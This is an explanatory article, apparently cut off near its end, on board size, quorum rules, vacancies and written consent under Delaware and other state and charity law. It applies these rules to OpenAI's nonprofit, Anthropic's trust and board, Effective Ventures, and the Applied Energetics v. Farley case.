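# Board size, quorum and vacancies at nonprofit and public-benefit AI developers

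## What a board does and how its seats fall empty

In November 2023, four people removed Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They sat on the board of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that governed the whole business. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University (OpenAI, 2023). Earlier that year the board had nine members. Altman was back in the job within days.

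A few AI developers have entrusted a public mission to a small board, or to a trust that elects one. The minimum number of people who can act for the whole organization depends on how many seats the board has, how many are empty, and how many directors must attend for a vote to count.

### What a board decides

The law gives final authority over a corporation to its board of directors. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate, or charter, is the founding document that a corporation files with the state, and the bylaws are a set of rules subordinate to it. Directors seldom run the business day to day. As Anthropic explains in an account of its own structure,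 the board selects and oversees the leadership, above all the chief executive, and the leaders hire and manage everyone else.

A board can delegate much of its work to committees of its own members, but it must make some decisions itself. In a modern Delaware corporation, no committee can change the bylaws or approve an action, such as a merger, that by law also needs the stockholders' approval.

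A single director has very little power. Directors decide as a group, and none of them can send a substitute to vote, because the others are entitled to that director's own judgment. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, took that view in 1915 and cited it again in its 2020 opinion in *Applied Energetics v. Farley*. Directors can attend by phone, and they count as present if everyone on the call can hear everyone else.

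Carlson and Calder (2018), in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, group the duties of a nonprofit's directors under care, loyalty and obedience. Care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding, loyalty requires them to put the organization's interests ahead of their own, and obedience requires them to follow the law and the stated mission. Their decisions do not have to be right, as long as they act with ordinary prudence and reasonably believe the decision serves the organization.

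### Who stands above the board

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. According to Anthropic, every key mechanism of accountability in corporate law pushes directors toward the stockholders' financial interests.

OpenAI, Inc. is a nonstock corporation under the Delaware Code, so it cannot issue capital stock and has no stockholders. Many of the rules about stockholders apply instead to its members, the people with the right to elect and remove directors. When the directors are themselves the members, as they were at OpenAI in 2016, the board chooses its own successors. Nobody has a claim on the profits either. A nonprofit may pay reasonable salaries, but it may not distribute its earnings to the people who control it.

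In most states, according to Carlson and Calder, only the attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) can sue over a charity director's breach of duty. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

State attorneys general have considerable power over nonprofits when they use it. Most states have adopted some version of a model nonprofit act under which the attorney general can remove directors or ask a court to dissolve the corporation. When OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024. The company changed the plan under pressure from her and her California counterpart, and she allowed the new version a year later.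 But Carlson and Calder, themselves former assistant attorneys general, note that this supervision does not extend to a charity's day-to-day affairs, and that complaints tend to come through the press, donors or whistleblowers. The United States has about 1.8 million nonprofits, according to Open Casebook's law-school text *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, and Foundations*. The Internal Revenue Service, which grants charities their tax exemption, was examining a shrinking number of them when Carlson and Calder wrote.

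Donors are a partial exception. Since 1964, California courts have let people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust sue to enforce it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied on those rulings in January 2026 when she allowed Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, to take his claim to trial (*Musk v. Altman*, FindLaw). Musk lost in May because the jury found that he had sued after the three-year time limit (Fortune, 2026), so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose.

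Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, a director, or an officer whose title is in dispute, can also ask the Court of Chancery whether a removal was valid. The court mainly considers whether the board followed its rules, with enough directors present and enough votes, and gives much less weight to whether the board decided well. Someone removed from a nonprofit has no stockholders to appeal to, so an error in counting directors or votes may be their best argument.

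### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shares and stockholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit specified in its charter. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's good over the long term.

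The public cannot enforce that balance. PBC directors owe the intended beneficiaries no duty, and only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over it. (At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less.)

Stockholders who do sue face a legal standard that favors directors, as the first Delaware ruling on the subject showed in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a private PBC that needed money and raised it from existing investors, on terms that would increase their stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders complained that the board committee in charge had not properly tested the market. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claims. In his view, PBC directors do not have to pursue the best value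 for stockholders alone, even when they sell control, and the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Simmerman and her coauthors, all lawyers at a firm that helped design Anthropic's governance, expect the ruling to give PBC boards significant protection and flexibility.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives directors more freedom in what they decide, while stockholders keep their votes. Anthropic similarly says that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public.

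OpenAI now has both a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under the company's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of stock. Anthropic is a PBC with no nonprofit above it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of stock and elects most of the board. Both organizations can therefore have vacancies among their directors and among the people who choose them.

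### Counting a seven-seat board

A board's authorized number is the number of seats it has, filled or not. If an organization's bylaws provide for seven directors and five people are serving, the authorized number is seven, the five are the directors in office, and the two empty seats are vacancies. Bylaws usually set the authorized number or a way of setting it. If the charter sets it, only a charter amendment can change it.

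The quorum is the number of directors who must attend a meeting before the board can make decisions. Delaware's default is a majority of the total number of directors, and courts there take "total number" to mean all seats, including vacant ones, as the Court of Chancery did in *Applied Energetics*. On a seven-seat board with two vacancies, four of the five remaining directors must therefore attend. If only directors in office counted, three would be enough.

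The vote threshold is the share of votes needed to pass a motion once there is a quorum. By default it is a majority of the directors present, so a motion needs three votes at a meeting of four or five directors. Three people can therefore bind an organization with seven board seats. A charter or bylaw can require a larger share, such as two thirds, which is called a supermajority.

Written consent lets a board decide by signature, without a meeting. In Delaware, directors' written consent must be unanimous, so if one member of a five-person board refuses to sign, the board has to meet to decide the matter. If the chief executive holds one of the five seats, the other four directors must hold a meeting to dismiss that person, unless the chief executive is willing to sign too.

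### How a seat empties

A Delaware director can resign at any time by written or electronic notice, and the seat becomes empty when the notice arrives, unless it gives a later date. Many resignations result from disagreements or from conflicts of interest, such as a director acquiring a stake or role in a rival. A director with a conflict over a single decision usually recuses themselves, which means withdrawing from that decision but keeping the seat. When the conflict affects most of what the board discusses, recusal becomes impractical and the director leaves.

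Seats also fall empty when directors disagree. The company in *Applied Energetics* was nearly dormant, and two of its three board seats were filled. George Farley wanted to revive the business, but his fellow director Levy thought it should close and resigned in February 2016, a few weeks after a meeting about the plan. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, five months after telling his cofounders that he would stop funding what might turn out to be their startup.

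A director may also have to leave the board after taking a new job, if the new employer competes with the organization or forbids outside directorships. A director's death can leave a seat empty without notice.

Directors can also lose their seats involuntarily, through removal. Holders of a majority of a company's shares can generally remove a director with or without cause, but if directors serve staggered terms, the default rule requires cause. At a nonstock corporation, the same rules apply to members instead of stockholders. The Court of Chancery can also remove a director after a felony conviction connected with the job or a judgment that the director was disloyal, but only if it finds bad faith and a need to prevent irreparable harm. Dismissing a chief executive may also open a board seat, as it did when OpenAI announced on the same day that Altman would leave both posts.

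A director of a Delaware corporation whose term has expired stays in office until a successor takes over, so an expired term does not by itself create a vacancy. That rule applies to corporate directors, whereas Anthropic's trustees belong to a trust. By the company's original account, they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Whether a trustee stays on after the year ends depends on the terms of the trust.

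Some seats are empty from the start because an organization can create a seat before it has anyone to fill it. When Anthropic set up its trust, it also added a board seat for its newer investors to fill. Adding seats can raise the quorum even while they are empty. If the seven-seat board raises its authorized number to nine and appoints nobody, it still has five directors, but a majority is now five, so all of them must attend.

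Finding a replacement director can be hard. After Levy left, Farley asked at least seven people to join the board, and all declined. He carried on alone for two years, and the court later held that his actions as sole director were invalid.

### Why a small board feels each loss

One departure removes less than 7% of the votes on a board of fifteen, but 20% on a board of five. If the five directors were split three to two and the one who leaves was in the majority, the remaining four are evenly split.

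The four remaining directors can split two against two, and a tie defeats a motion because it needs the votes of more than half of those present. On the seven-seat board, the quorum is still four, so any one of them can also stop the board from acting by not attending.

Committees run short of eligible members sooner than the board does. Delaware law protects a deal in which directors have a personal interest if disinterested directors approve it, but when most of the board has an interest, the approval must come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors. If three of five directors in office are conflicted, only two can serve on that committee. If either leaves, the board cannot use the protection until it finds another disinterested director.

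OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model. Under OpenAI's 2025 commitments to Delaware, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit who does not also sit on the board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation. The commitments require only two such directors, including the chair. If the nonprofit had only two and the chair resigned, one remaining director would be eligible to take over.

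## How few directors the law and good-practice codes allow

Delaware law allows a corporation to have a single director, who must be a human being rather than another company. This minimum applies to every corporation organized under the state's general corporation law. It also applies to a nonstock corporation unless the charter provides otherwise, so OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic start from the same legal minimum.

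That minimum applies to the authorized number of directors, so it does not allow the last person left on a larger board to act alone. George Farley's acts as sole director were invalid even though Delaware law would have let his company set its board at one. To run with one director, a corporation first has to reduce its authorized number to one by a valid procedure.

California's law on charitable nonprofits also allows a single director, according to the version FindLaw publishes as current to January 2026. If the nonprofit has members, they must approve any bylaw that changes a fixed board size or the minimum or maximum of a permitted range.

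### A California charity incorporated in Delaware

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, but California's rule on board size does not govern its nonprofit. Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts generally apply the law of the state that chartered a corporation to its internal affairs, including the number of directors and how they vote. This spares a corporation that operates in several states from having to follow conflicting board rules. A charity chartered in Delaware can therefore do all its work in California and still take its minimum board size from Delaware law. The minimum is one director in both states, so the choice of state matters more for related rules, such as who must approve a change in board size.

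California still supervises the charity's money and its conduct in the state. An out-of-state charity that does business or holds property there must register with the attorney general and file financial reports, and a large one must also have an audit committee. California's attorney general could therefore press OpenAI over its restructuring but had no say over the number of directors on the nonprofit's board.

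### States that require three

North Carolina allowed nonprofits to have just one director when the North Carolina Center for Nonprofits published *Modernizing North Carolina Nonprofit Laws Could Cut Red Tape and Improve Accountability* (2023), which called for a minimum of three. According to the paper, many other states set the minimum at three, as does the Model Nonprofit Corporation Act, a template that legislatures can adopt in whole or in part. The Center's main argument was that if a sole director has a conflict of interest, nobody else can make the decision, and the nonprofit may be unable to act.

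The Center accepted that one director can be enough for a foundation set up by one person or family. It also wanted leeway for a nonprofit that is closing down, because directors tend to resign during the process and few people want to join a board that will soon dissolve.

| Place | Fewest directors | Organizations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 1 | All corporations; a nonstock corporation's charter can provide otherwise |
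| California | 1 | Charitable nonprofits |
| North Carolina (2023) | 1 | Nonprofits |
| Washington State | 1, or 3 for a public charity | Nonprofits |
| New York | 3 | Nonprofits |
| Minnesota | 3 | Nonprofits |
| Vermont | 3 | Nonprofits |
| District of Columbia | 3 | Nonprofits |
| Scotland | 3 | Scottish charitable incorporated organisations (SCIOs), one of several legal forms |

A resignation can leave a three-seat board with two directors, and jurisdictions treat that shortfall differently. The New York State Senate's *Number of directors* (2015) applies the state's minimum to the "entire board", which includes vacant seats, so a nonprofit with three seats and two directors in office still meets it. The Code of the District of Columbia's *Number of directors* and the Vermont General Assembly's *Number of directors* both bar a nonprofit from lowering its number of directors below three,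 but neither sets a penalty for a vacant seat.

The Washington State Legislature's *Number of directors* (2023) expressly allows a public charity to fall below the three-director minimum after a death, incapacity, resignation or removal, as long as whoever elects the board makes "reasonable and prompt efforts" to add more. It sets no deadline, so a charity that searches diligently but finds no one could remain short for a long time.

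A board may lose so many directors that it can no longer hold a valid meeting to replace them. Minnesota addresses this problem for boards that choose their own successors. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Number* (2023), if such a board drops below three directors, or below a higher minimum in its bylaws, a majority of the directors still in office may elect enough people to restore it. If only two directors remained, both would have to agree, while a sole remaining director could act alone.

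### Bylaws that set a range

Bylaws can set a minimum and maximum board size and leave the exact number to a later decision. BoardSource's *Sample Bylaws* (2017), a template from an American organization that advises nonprofit boards, has such a clause, with both numbers left blank for each nonprofit to fill in.

Suppose a Delaware nonprofit's bylaws let the board set its own size at five to nine directors, and the board has set it at nine. Four directors then leave. The authorized number is still nine, and under the default rules the quorum is five, so all five remaining directors must attend a meeting for it to have a quorum. At that meeting they can vote to reduce the number to five, which eliminates the four vacancies without amending the bylaws or breaking any rule.

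The change also lowers the number of directors needed to make a decision. With nine seats, five directors must attend and three of them must agree. With five seats, three must attend and two must agree.

A fifth departure before the vote would have left four directors, one short of the quorum. They could not have fixed this by choosing a smaller board size within the range the bylaws allowed. Four directors would also have been below the range's minimum of five.

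If the bylaws had instead fixed the board at nine, reducing it would have required amending them. A range avoids that step. A board that elects its own members can then leave seats empty and later lower the number to match, without asking anyone outside the board.

A majority cannot use a board-size range to remove a director mid-term, at least where the bylaws or the law contain the usual protection. BoardSource's template and New York's statute both provide that a reduction may not shorten a sitting director's term. If the directors themselves change the number, New York also requires a majority of the entire board, including vacant seats, to vote for it. On a nine-seat board with five directors in office, all five would have to vote yes, whereas Delaware's default would require only three of the five.

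Some boards adopt a size range but never fix a number within it, so it is unclear how many seats are vacant. *Board Meeting Math* (Lawyers Alliance for New York, 2023) sets out New York's rule for this case as a decision tree. The entire board is the number of directors within the range who were elected or appointed as of the most recent election, plus any whose terms have not yet expired. If a nonprofit with a range of five to nine had eight directors after its last election and two have since resigned, its entire board is still eight. If the next election leaves it with six directors, the entire board becomes six without a vote to change its size, and the default quorum falls from five to four.

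The section of Delaware's code on board size has no such rule. A Delaware board that can set its size within a wide range therefore needs a clear record of the number it chose, because the quorum depends on that number.

California limits how wide the range between the minimum and maximum number of directors can be, but only for ordinary companies. According to the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), the maximum may not exceed twice the minimum, minus one, so a company with a minimum of five directors can have a maximum of nine. The minimum is therefore always a majority of the maximum.

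California's law on charitable nonprofits does not cap the maximum number of directors relative to the minimum, and neither does Delaware's. OpenAI's nonprofit once had a range of one to seven directors. A California business corporation could not have adopted that range, because a maximum of seven requires a minimum of at least four.

### Voluntary standards

Charity evaluators and advisers mostly ask for more directors than the law does. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which reports on American charities for donors, wants boards to have at least five voting members. Its *BBB Standards for Charity Accountability* explains that this requirement is meant to keep power from concentrating in one or two people and to bring in a variety of opinions and skills. The Alliance adds that five is a minimum and "not an ideal number".

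Under Delaware's default voting rules, a board of five can pass a motion without three directors agreeing to it. Three of the five make a quorum, and two of those three can pass a motion. Two votes can also be enough on a board of three. The smallest board that requires at least three votes has six seats, because four directors must then attend and three is a majority of four. Compared with a board of three, a board of five makes it more likely that other directors will be present to object, and a bylaw can require more votes.

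The Alliance checks a roster of the people who can vote, so an empty seat does not count. A charity with four directors in office would fail the standard even if its bylaws authorize seven. Failing would hurt the charity's reputation but would not invalidate its directors' decisions. The Alliance publishes a report on each charity with a finding for each of its 20 standards, and this charity would receive "Standard is Not Met" for board size. Taylor explains in *Wise Giving Wednesday* that charities that meet the standards are BBB Accredited Charities.

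The Alliance's limit on paid directors can require a board much larger than five. The charity may pay at most one voting member, or 10% of them if that is more, whether directly or through a close relative. A board therefore needs at least twenty members to have two paid ones.

These numbers may change because the Alliance is rewriting and streamlining its standards. It aimed to have a draft ready for charities and donors to comment on in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *BBB Charity Standards Revision Project*. In July 2026 the published minimum was still five.

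Independent Sector, a national association of nonprofits and foundations, also recommends at least five directors, except at very small organizations, so that boards have enough people for full deliberation and diversity of thinking. The North Carolina Center for Nonprofits recommends the same number in its guide to good practice, though it was asking for a legal minimum of three. Neither recommendation is binding.

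In England and Wales, a charity's governing document usually states the minimum number of trustees, the people who govern it. In its *Trustee board* guidance, the Charity Commission, the official regulator, tells charities that they must follow that document and gives no general minimum. *How can charity board diversity be achieved?*, an article from the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars, cites the same guidance as recommending at least three unconnected trustees, but the current version contains no such recommendation. When the Commission announced refreshed guidance in May 2025, however, it reported from its casework that good governance is hard to establish on a board with multiple personal ties.

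A minimum set in a charity's governing document is binding, unlike the Alliance's minimum of five. The Charity Commission's *Trustee resignation* page tells charities to check, before accepting a resignation, that it will not take them below their stated minimum, and to find a replacement before the trustee leaves. A Delaware board cannot do this if a director resigns with immediate effect. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that some charities still fall below their minimum. Decisions may be at risk if the shortfall also leaves too few trustees at a meeting, because the official guidance *Charity meetings making decisions and voting* warns that any decision could be invalid if trustees do not follow the governing document's rules on meetings, which normally include a quorum.

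According to *Who will run the charity*, by Scotland's charity regulator, OSCR, the law requires a Scottish charitable incorporated organisation (SCIO) to have at least three trustees but sets no number for charities in other legal forms.

### Applying the minimums to AI developers

When Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, the company announced an initial board of three: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts the change in a study of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A board of three met Delaware's minimum of one and would have met New York's minimum of three, but it fell short of the BBB Wise Giving Alliance's standard of five.

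The six-person board that preceded it met the Alliance's minimum size, but half of its members worked for OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The Alliance counts staff of an affiliated business as paid directors only if accounting rules require the charity and the business to publish combined financial statements. If all three had counted as paid, the nonprofit would have needed thirty directors to meet the standard.

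Charity standards do not cover a public benefit corporation (PBC) such as Anthropic, and its investors may influence the number of board seats more than any statute does. According to Fan and Nguyen, venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, commonly insist on board seats to reduce their risk. A startup that has promised seats to several investors cannot keep a board of one, even though Delaware law would allow it.

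Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. This would not necessarily make boards larger, because a board committee in a modern Delaware corporation can have just one director. Legislators would also have to set a minimum committee size to guarantee that several directors examine safety questions.

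## How many directors must attend and agree

Under the defaults in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the directors at a meeting must number more than half of all board seats, including vacant ones, and a majority of those present must agree. The charter or bylaws can raise either number.

On a board with n seats, the quorum q and the fewest votes v that can carry a decision are:

q = floor(n/2) + 1

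v = floor(q/2) + 1

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number. Half of seven is 3.5, which rounds down to 3, and adding one gives a seven-seat board a quorum of 4. If only 4 directors attend, half is 2, so 3 votes pass a motion.

| Seats | Default quorum | Fewest votes that can carry a decision | Vacancies the board can have and still meet | Lowest quorum the bylaws can set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
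| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The minimum number of votes needed to pass a decision grows more slowly than the number of seats. A three-seat board needs two thirds of its possible votes, while a nine-seat board can act with one third. On very large boards, the share approaches one quarter. Adding a seventh seat to a six-seat board changes neither the quorum nor the minimum number of votes, but it lets the board lose one more director and still meet.

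The formulas assume that each director has one vote. A Delaware charter can give some directors more, and the law then counts majorities by votes instead of by people. Suppose one of five directors has three votes and the others have one each. A quorum is then four of the seven votes, so the director with three votes and any one colleague are enough. If only those two attend, the director with three votes can pass a motion even if the other votes against it.

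### How attendance changes the vote

When more directors attend than the quorum requires, more of them may have to agree. Suppose a seven-seat board has no vacancies and a quorum of four, and three directors support a motion that the other four oppose. If none of the opponents attend, the board has no quorum. If one or two attend, the board has a quorum and the motion passes with three votes. If three attend, the motion needs four of the six votes and fails on a tie. If all four attend, it fails by three votes to four.

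The opponents can therefore block the motion if at least three of them attend or if none do. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because a motion needs a majority of everyone present.

### Lowering the quorum

Unless the charter forbids it, the bylaws of a Delaware corporation can lower the quorum to as little as one third of the total number of directors. With that quorum, three directors on a nine-seat board could hold a meeting, and two of them could make a decision. On a three-seat board, one director could act alone, even if the other two seats were vacant.

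Nonstock corporations have more freedom under section 141(j) of the Delaware Code. Their charters can set a quorum below one third, so a nine-seat nonprofit could let two directors hold a meeting. The charter can also provide for a different way of managing the corporation. These changes must be in the charter, not just the bylaws. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply.

Anthropic has stockholders, so it cannot set its quorum below one third of the board. OpenAI's nonprofit could set a lower quorum in its charter, and the number of directors it needed in November 2023 depended on its quorum clause.

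### Counting seats or counting people

A quorum can be a majority of all authorized seats or a majority of the directors in office. The two numbers are the same when the board is full. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (2020), the judge, Laster, recounted an older dispute in which the difference decided the outcome.

In 1939 the stockholders of the Belle Isle Corporation increased its board from seven seats to ten, but nobody ever filled the three new seats. In 1944 four of the seven directors in office met and issued 75,000 shares. The Court of Chancery held in 1946 that the shares were invalid because the meeting had no quorum, which required six directors, a majority of all ten seats.

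If d is the number of directors in office, a quorum counted on them is floor(d/2) + 1. On a board with nine authorized seats, the two methods diverge as directors leave:

| Directors in office | Quorum counted on all nine seats | Quorum counted on directors in office | Fewest votes under the count of directors in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 (the board cannot meet) | 3 | 2 |
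| 3 | 5 (the board cannot meet) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 (the board cannot meet) | 1 | 1 |

If the quorum is based on all seats, including vacant ones, the board can no longer do ordinary business once a fifth director leaves. The remaining directors can still fill vacancies, but they must do so before they can approve a budget or dismiss an executive.

Counting only directors in office avoids that paralysis, but it concentrates power in whoever remains. On a nine-seat board, two people can make decisions after six departures, and one person can after eight. Directors who drive out their colleagues also benefit, because they need fewer allies at the next meeting. If vacant seats counted too, the remaining directors could be unable to act.

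Some laws calculate a quorum differently depending on whether the board's size is fixed. CNMI Law's *Quorum and Voting*, a statute of the Northern Mariana Islands (a US commonwealth), requires a majority of the fixed number of directors if a company has a fixed board size. If the company has only a range and hasn't set a number within it, the quorum is a majority of the directors in office immediately before the meeting begins.

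Delaware counts vacant seats when calculating a board's quorum, but not a committee's. Under the Delaware Code, a committee's default quorum is a majority of the directors "then serving" on it. If two members of a five-member committee leave, two of the remaining three can hold a meeting. A five-seat board with two vacancies would need all three remaining directors.

A Delaware company with stockholders can base its quorum on the number of directors in office if its bylaws say so, but the quorum must still be at least one-third of all seats, including vacant ones. On a nine-seat board, at least three directors must attend. If only three remained, all of them would have to attend, and two would be too few for a quorum. A nonprofit could remove that minimum in its charter.

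### Notice of meetings

A quorum of directors cannot meet in secret. Every director has a right to know when regular meetings are held and to receive proper notice of special meetings. A court can invalidate what the board does at a meeting that was secret or lacked proper notice.

Laster quotes a 1915 Delaware case, which reasoned that each member has a right to be heard and that the law presumes absent members might have changed the majority's mind. On a nine-seat board, five directors who all favor a motion have more than enough votes to pass it, but the decision would be open to challenge if they did not tell the other four about the meeting. Directors who receive notice and choose not to come give up that objection, as do directors who sign a waiver of notice beforehand.

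### Why written consent must be unanimous

Ernest Folk, who reviewed Delaware's corporate law for a revision committee in the 1960s, considered whether a majority of directors should be able to act by signing a document. He saw that if only some directors signed, nobody could be sure the others had known about the decision, whereas signatures from every director would prove that they all knew. He also wanted to preserve meetings so that directors could exchange ideas and perhaps come to agree.

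A written consent also needs signatures from enough directors to make a quorum. Farley argued that unanimous consent from the directors in office was sufficient, even if there was only one. Laster rejected this because the statute lets directors approve by signature only what they could have approved at a meeting. He also cited provisions that expressly let fewer directors act, such as those on filling vacancies and those on emergencies, when emergency bylaws can count whichever directors attend as a quorum. Those provisions would be pointless if a depleted board could always sign a consent instead.

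A nine-seat board with four directors in office therefore cannot use written consent for ordinary business at all.

Under the Delaware Code, a person can agree to a board decision up to 60 days before it takes effect, even before joining the board. The consent counts if that person is a director when it takes effect and has not withdrawn it, so incoming directors can prepare their first decisions before taking office.

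Section 141(j) allows a nonstock corporation's charter to depart from the rest of section 141, so the charter could presumably let a majority of directors act by signature.

### Directors with a conflict of interest

A director with a personal interest in a decision can still count toward the quorum. The Delaware Code expressly allows this when a corporation deals with one of its own directors or officers, or with a business in which they have an interest. The general quorum rule also has no exception for conflicts, so a chief executive who sits on the board counts as present at a meeting about whether to dismiss them.

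Suppose a seven-seat board has five directors in office, and two of them have a financial interest in a contract. The quorum is four, so the three disinterested directors cannot hold the meeting by themselves. At least one of the conflicted directors must attend, even if that director does not vote.

The contract then has to pass two tests. To gain the law's protection for deals with insiders, it needs the votes of a majority of the disinterested directors in office, here two of three. The ordinary voting rule requires a majority of the directors present, here three of four. If two disinterested directors vote yes, the third votes no and the conflicted director abstains, the contract qualifies for the protection but the motion fails. The protection does not block a claim that the board never validly approved the contract.

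Delaware lets directors without a conflict of interest make a few decisions without a quorum. For example, when a sitting director who is being sued asks the corporation to pay for the defense or a settlement, the directors who are not parties to the case can decide by majority vote whether that director qualifies for payment, however few they are.

Recusal can also affect much more than a single vote. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that hosted projects in the effective altruism movement, had received money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. One trustee, Nick Beckstead, ran the FTX Foundation, and another, Will MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to one of its funds. According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the British charity excluded both men from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy and classed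 them as "non-participating" trustees.

According to *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*, the exclusion soon extended to many other decisions for which FTX's effect on the charities was important context. Beckstead left both boards in August 2023 because he could no longer contribute enough. MacAskill had planned to stay on the British board until it found new trustees, but *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* reports that recruitment took longer than expected, and he left in September.

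For at least nine months, two people held seats on the British board but could not do much of the work. A board can fill a vacancy, but it cannot appoint a substitute for a recused trustee who is still in office. The Charity Commission found that the remaining trustees had acted quickly and diligently. It also warned other charities that conflicts are more likely on a small board.

When Robinson became chief executive of the American charity, its board had four members and the British board had three. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson also considered this too few for charities that meant to continue indefinitely. A small board may be unable to operate if someone has a conflict, resigns or cannot vote. Robinson planned to have five directors at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the hosted projects, once it became independent. If one member of a three-person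 board is recused, the other two must agree on everything, whereas a board of five can still settle a disagreement by majority vote with two members recused.

### A sole director on a three-seat board

Five days after his fellow director resigned in February 2016, Farley signed a "Written Consent of Board of Directors" for Applied Energetics, a defense technology company. It issued shares to several people, including 20 million to Farley himself. He awarded himself another 5 million shares as the only member of a committee that the board had suspended in 2012. He also gave himself a salary of $150,000 a year.

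Farley had shown a draft to the company's lawyers, who replied that its form would be fine if the board consisted of only one person. "I am the only board member," Farley answered. He was the only director in office, but the board still had three seats. Two law firms then issued opinions supporting the validity of the new shares.

Other people missed the problem too. Some stockholders sued Farley in January 2017 over the share issuances without arguing that a sole director lacked authority to make them. The stockholders who removed Farley in March 2018 did not make that argument either, nor did the company when it first sued that July. The argument did not succeed until January 2019, when the court temporarily barred the transfer of the shares.

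Laster issued a final ruling in August 2020 that a three-seat board needed two directors to act, whether they met or signed a consent. The number of seats was open to some dispute because the minutes of the 2012 meeting that cut the board from six seats to three were unsigned. This made no difference, since a six-seat board would have needed four directors.

Farley's lawyers also argued that the company had changed its bylaws through its conduct, either by reducing the board to one seat or by lowering the quorum to one third. Delaware courts accept that a long and consistent practice can change a bylaw, but only if the people following the practice have the authority to make the change. Farley lacked that authority because amending a bylaw also takes a quorum. The stockholders had it, but Laster did not accept their inaction as consent.

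The company's bylaws let the board set its own size, so the last two directors could have avoided the problem by voting to reduce the board to one seat when one of them left.

Farley had given 20 million of the shares to a company owned by his wife and children, and these remained invalid too. Delaware law can protect a buyer who pays for defective shares without knowing about the defect, but the family company had received its shares as a gift.

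### Void acts, voidable acts and ratification

A void act has no legal effect, and under the traditional rule nobody could make it valid later. A voidable act stands unless a court sets it aside, and the people with the proper authority can approve it afterward. Delaware courts used to treat stock as void if a company issued it in violation of the corporation statute. A single mistake could then put later transactions in doubt, because the invalid shares might have elected the directors who approved them.

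Since April 2014, Delaware's corporation law has let a board ratify a defective act by following a set procedure (section 204) and let the Court of Chancery declare the act valid or invalid (section 205). Ratification is itself a board decision, so a sole director on a three-seat board would first have to appoint another director. The corporation, any director or stockholder, and certain other people can ask the court for a ruling.

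Applied Energetics argued that no one could repair what Farley had done because, without enough directors for a quorum, the company had no power to act. Laster disagreed, distinguishing a corporation's powers from the authorization to use them. A Delaware corporation has no power to run a bank, for example, whichever directors approve the plan, but it does have the power to issue shares and pay its officers. Farley had failed to obtain proper authorization, and sections 204 and 205 exist to repair that kind of failure.

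In an earlier case, a Delaware court had questioned whether a company could ratify a financing after its largest common stockholder had deliberately withheld a required consent. The legislature then amended section 204, which now makes clear that a missing approval does not put an act beyond the corporation's power, as McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) explain in a column on Farley's case.

Ratification also requires that someone tried to act at the time. A company cannot use it to backdate a decision or invent one it now wishes it had made. Farley's evidence for the shares was signed consents, a stock certificate and public filings. The evidence for the salary was much weaker, with no minutes or signed resolution. Laster left for trial the question of whether the court should validate either of them.

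The law gives a board a way to repair a decision made without a quorum. But until a later board or a judge approves the decision, people who received shares, salaries or appointments under it cannot be sure that these are valid.

### Two members of the National Labor Relations Board

Public bodies have also tried to keep working without enough members. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a US agency that rules on disputes between employers and workers, has five seats, and federal law sets its quorum at three. In December 2007 it had four members and expected to lose two at the end of the month.

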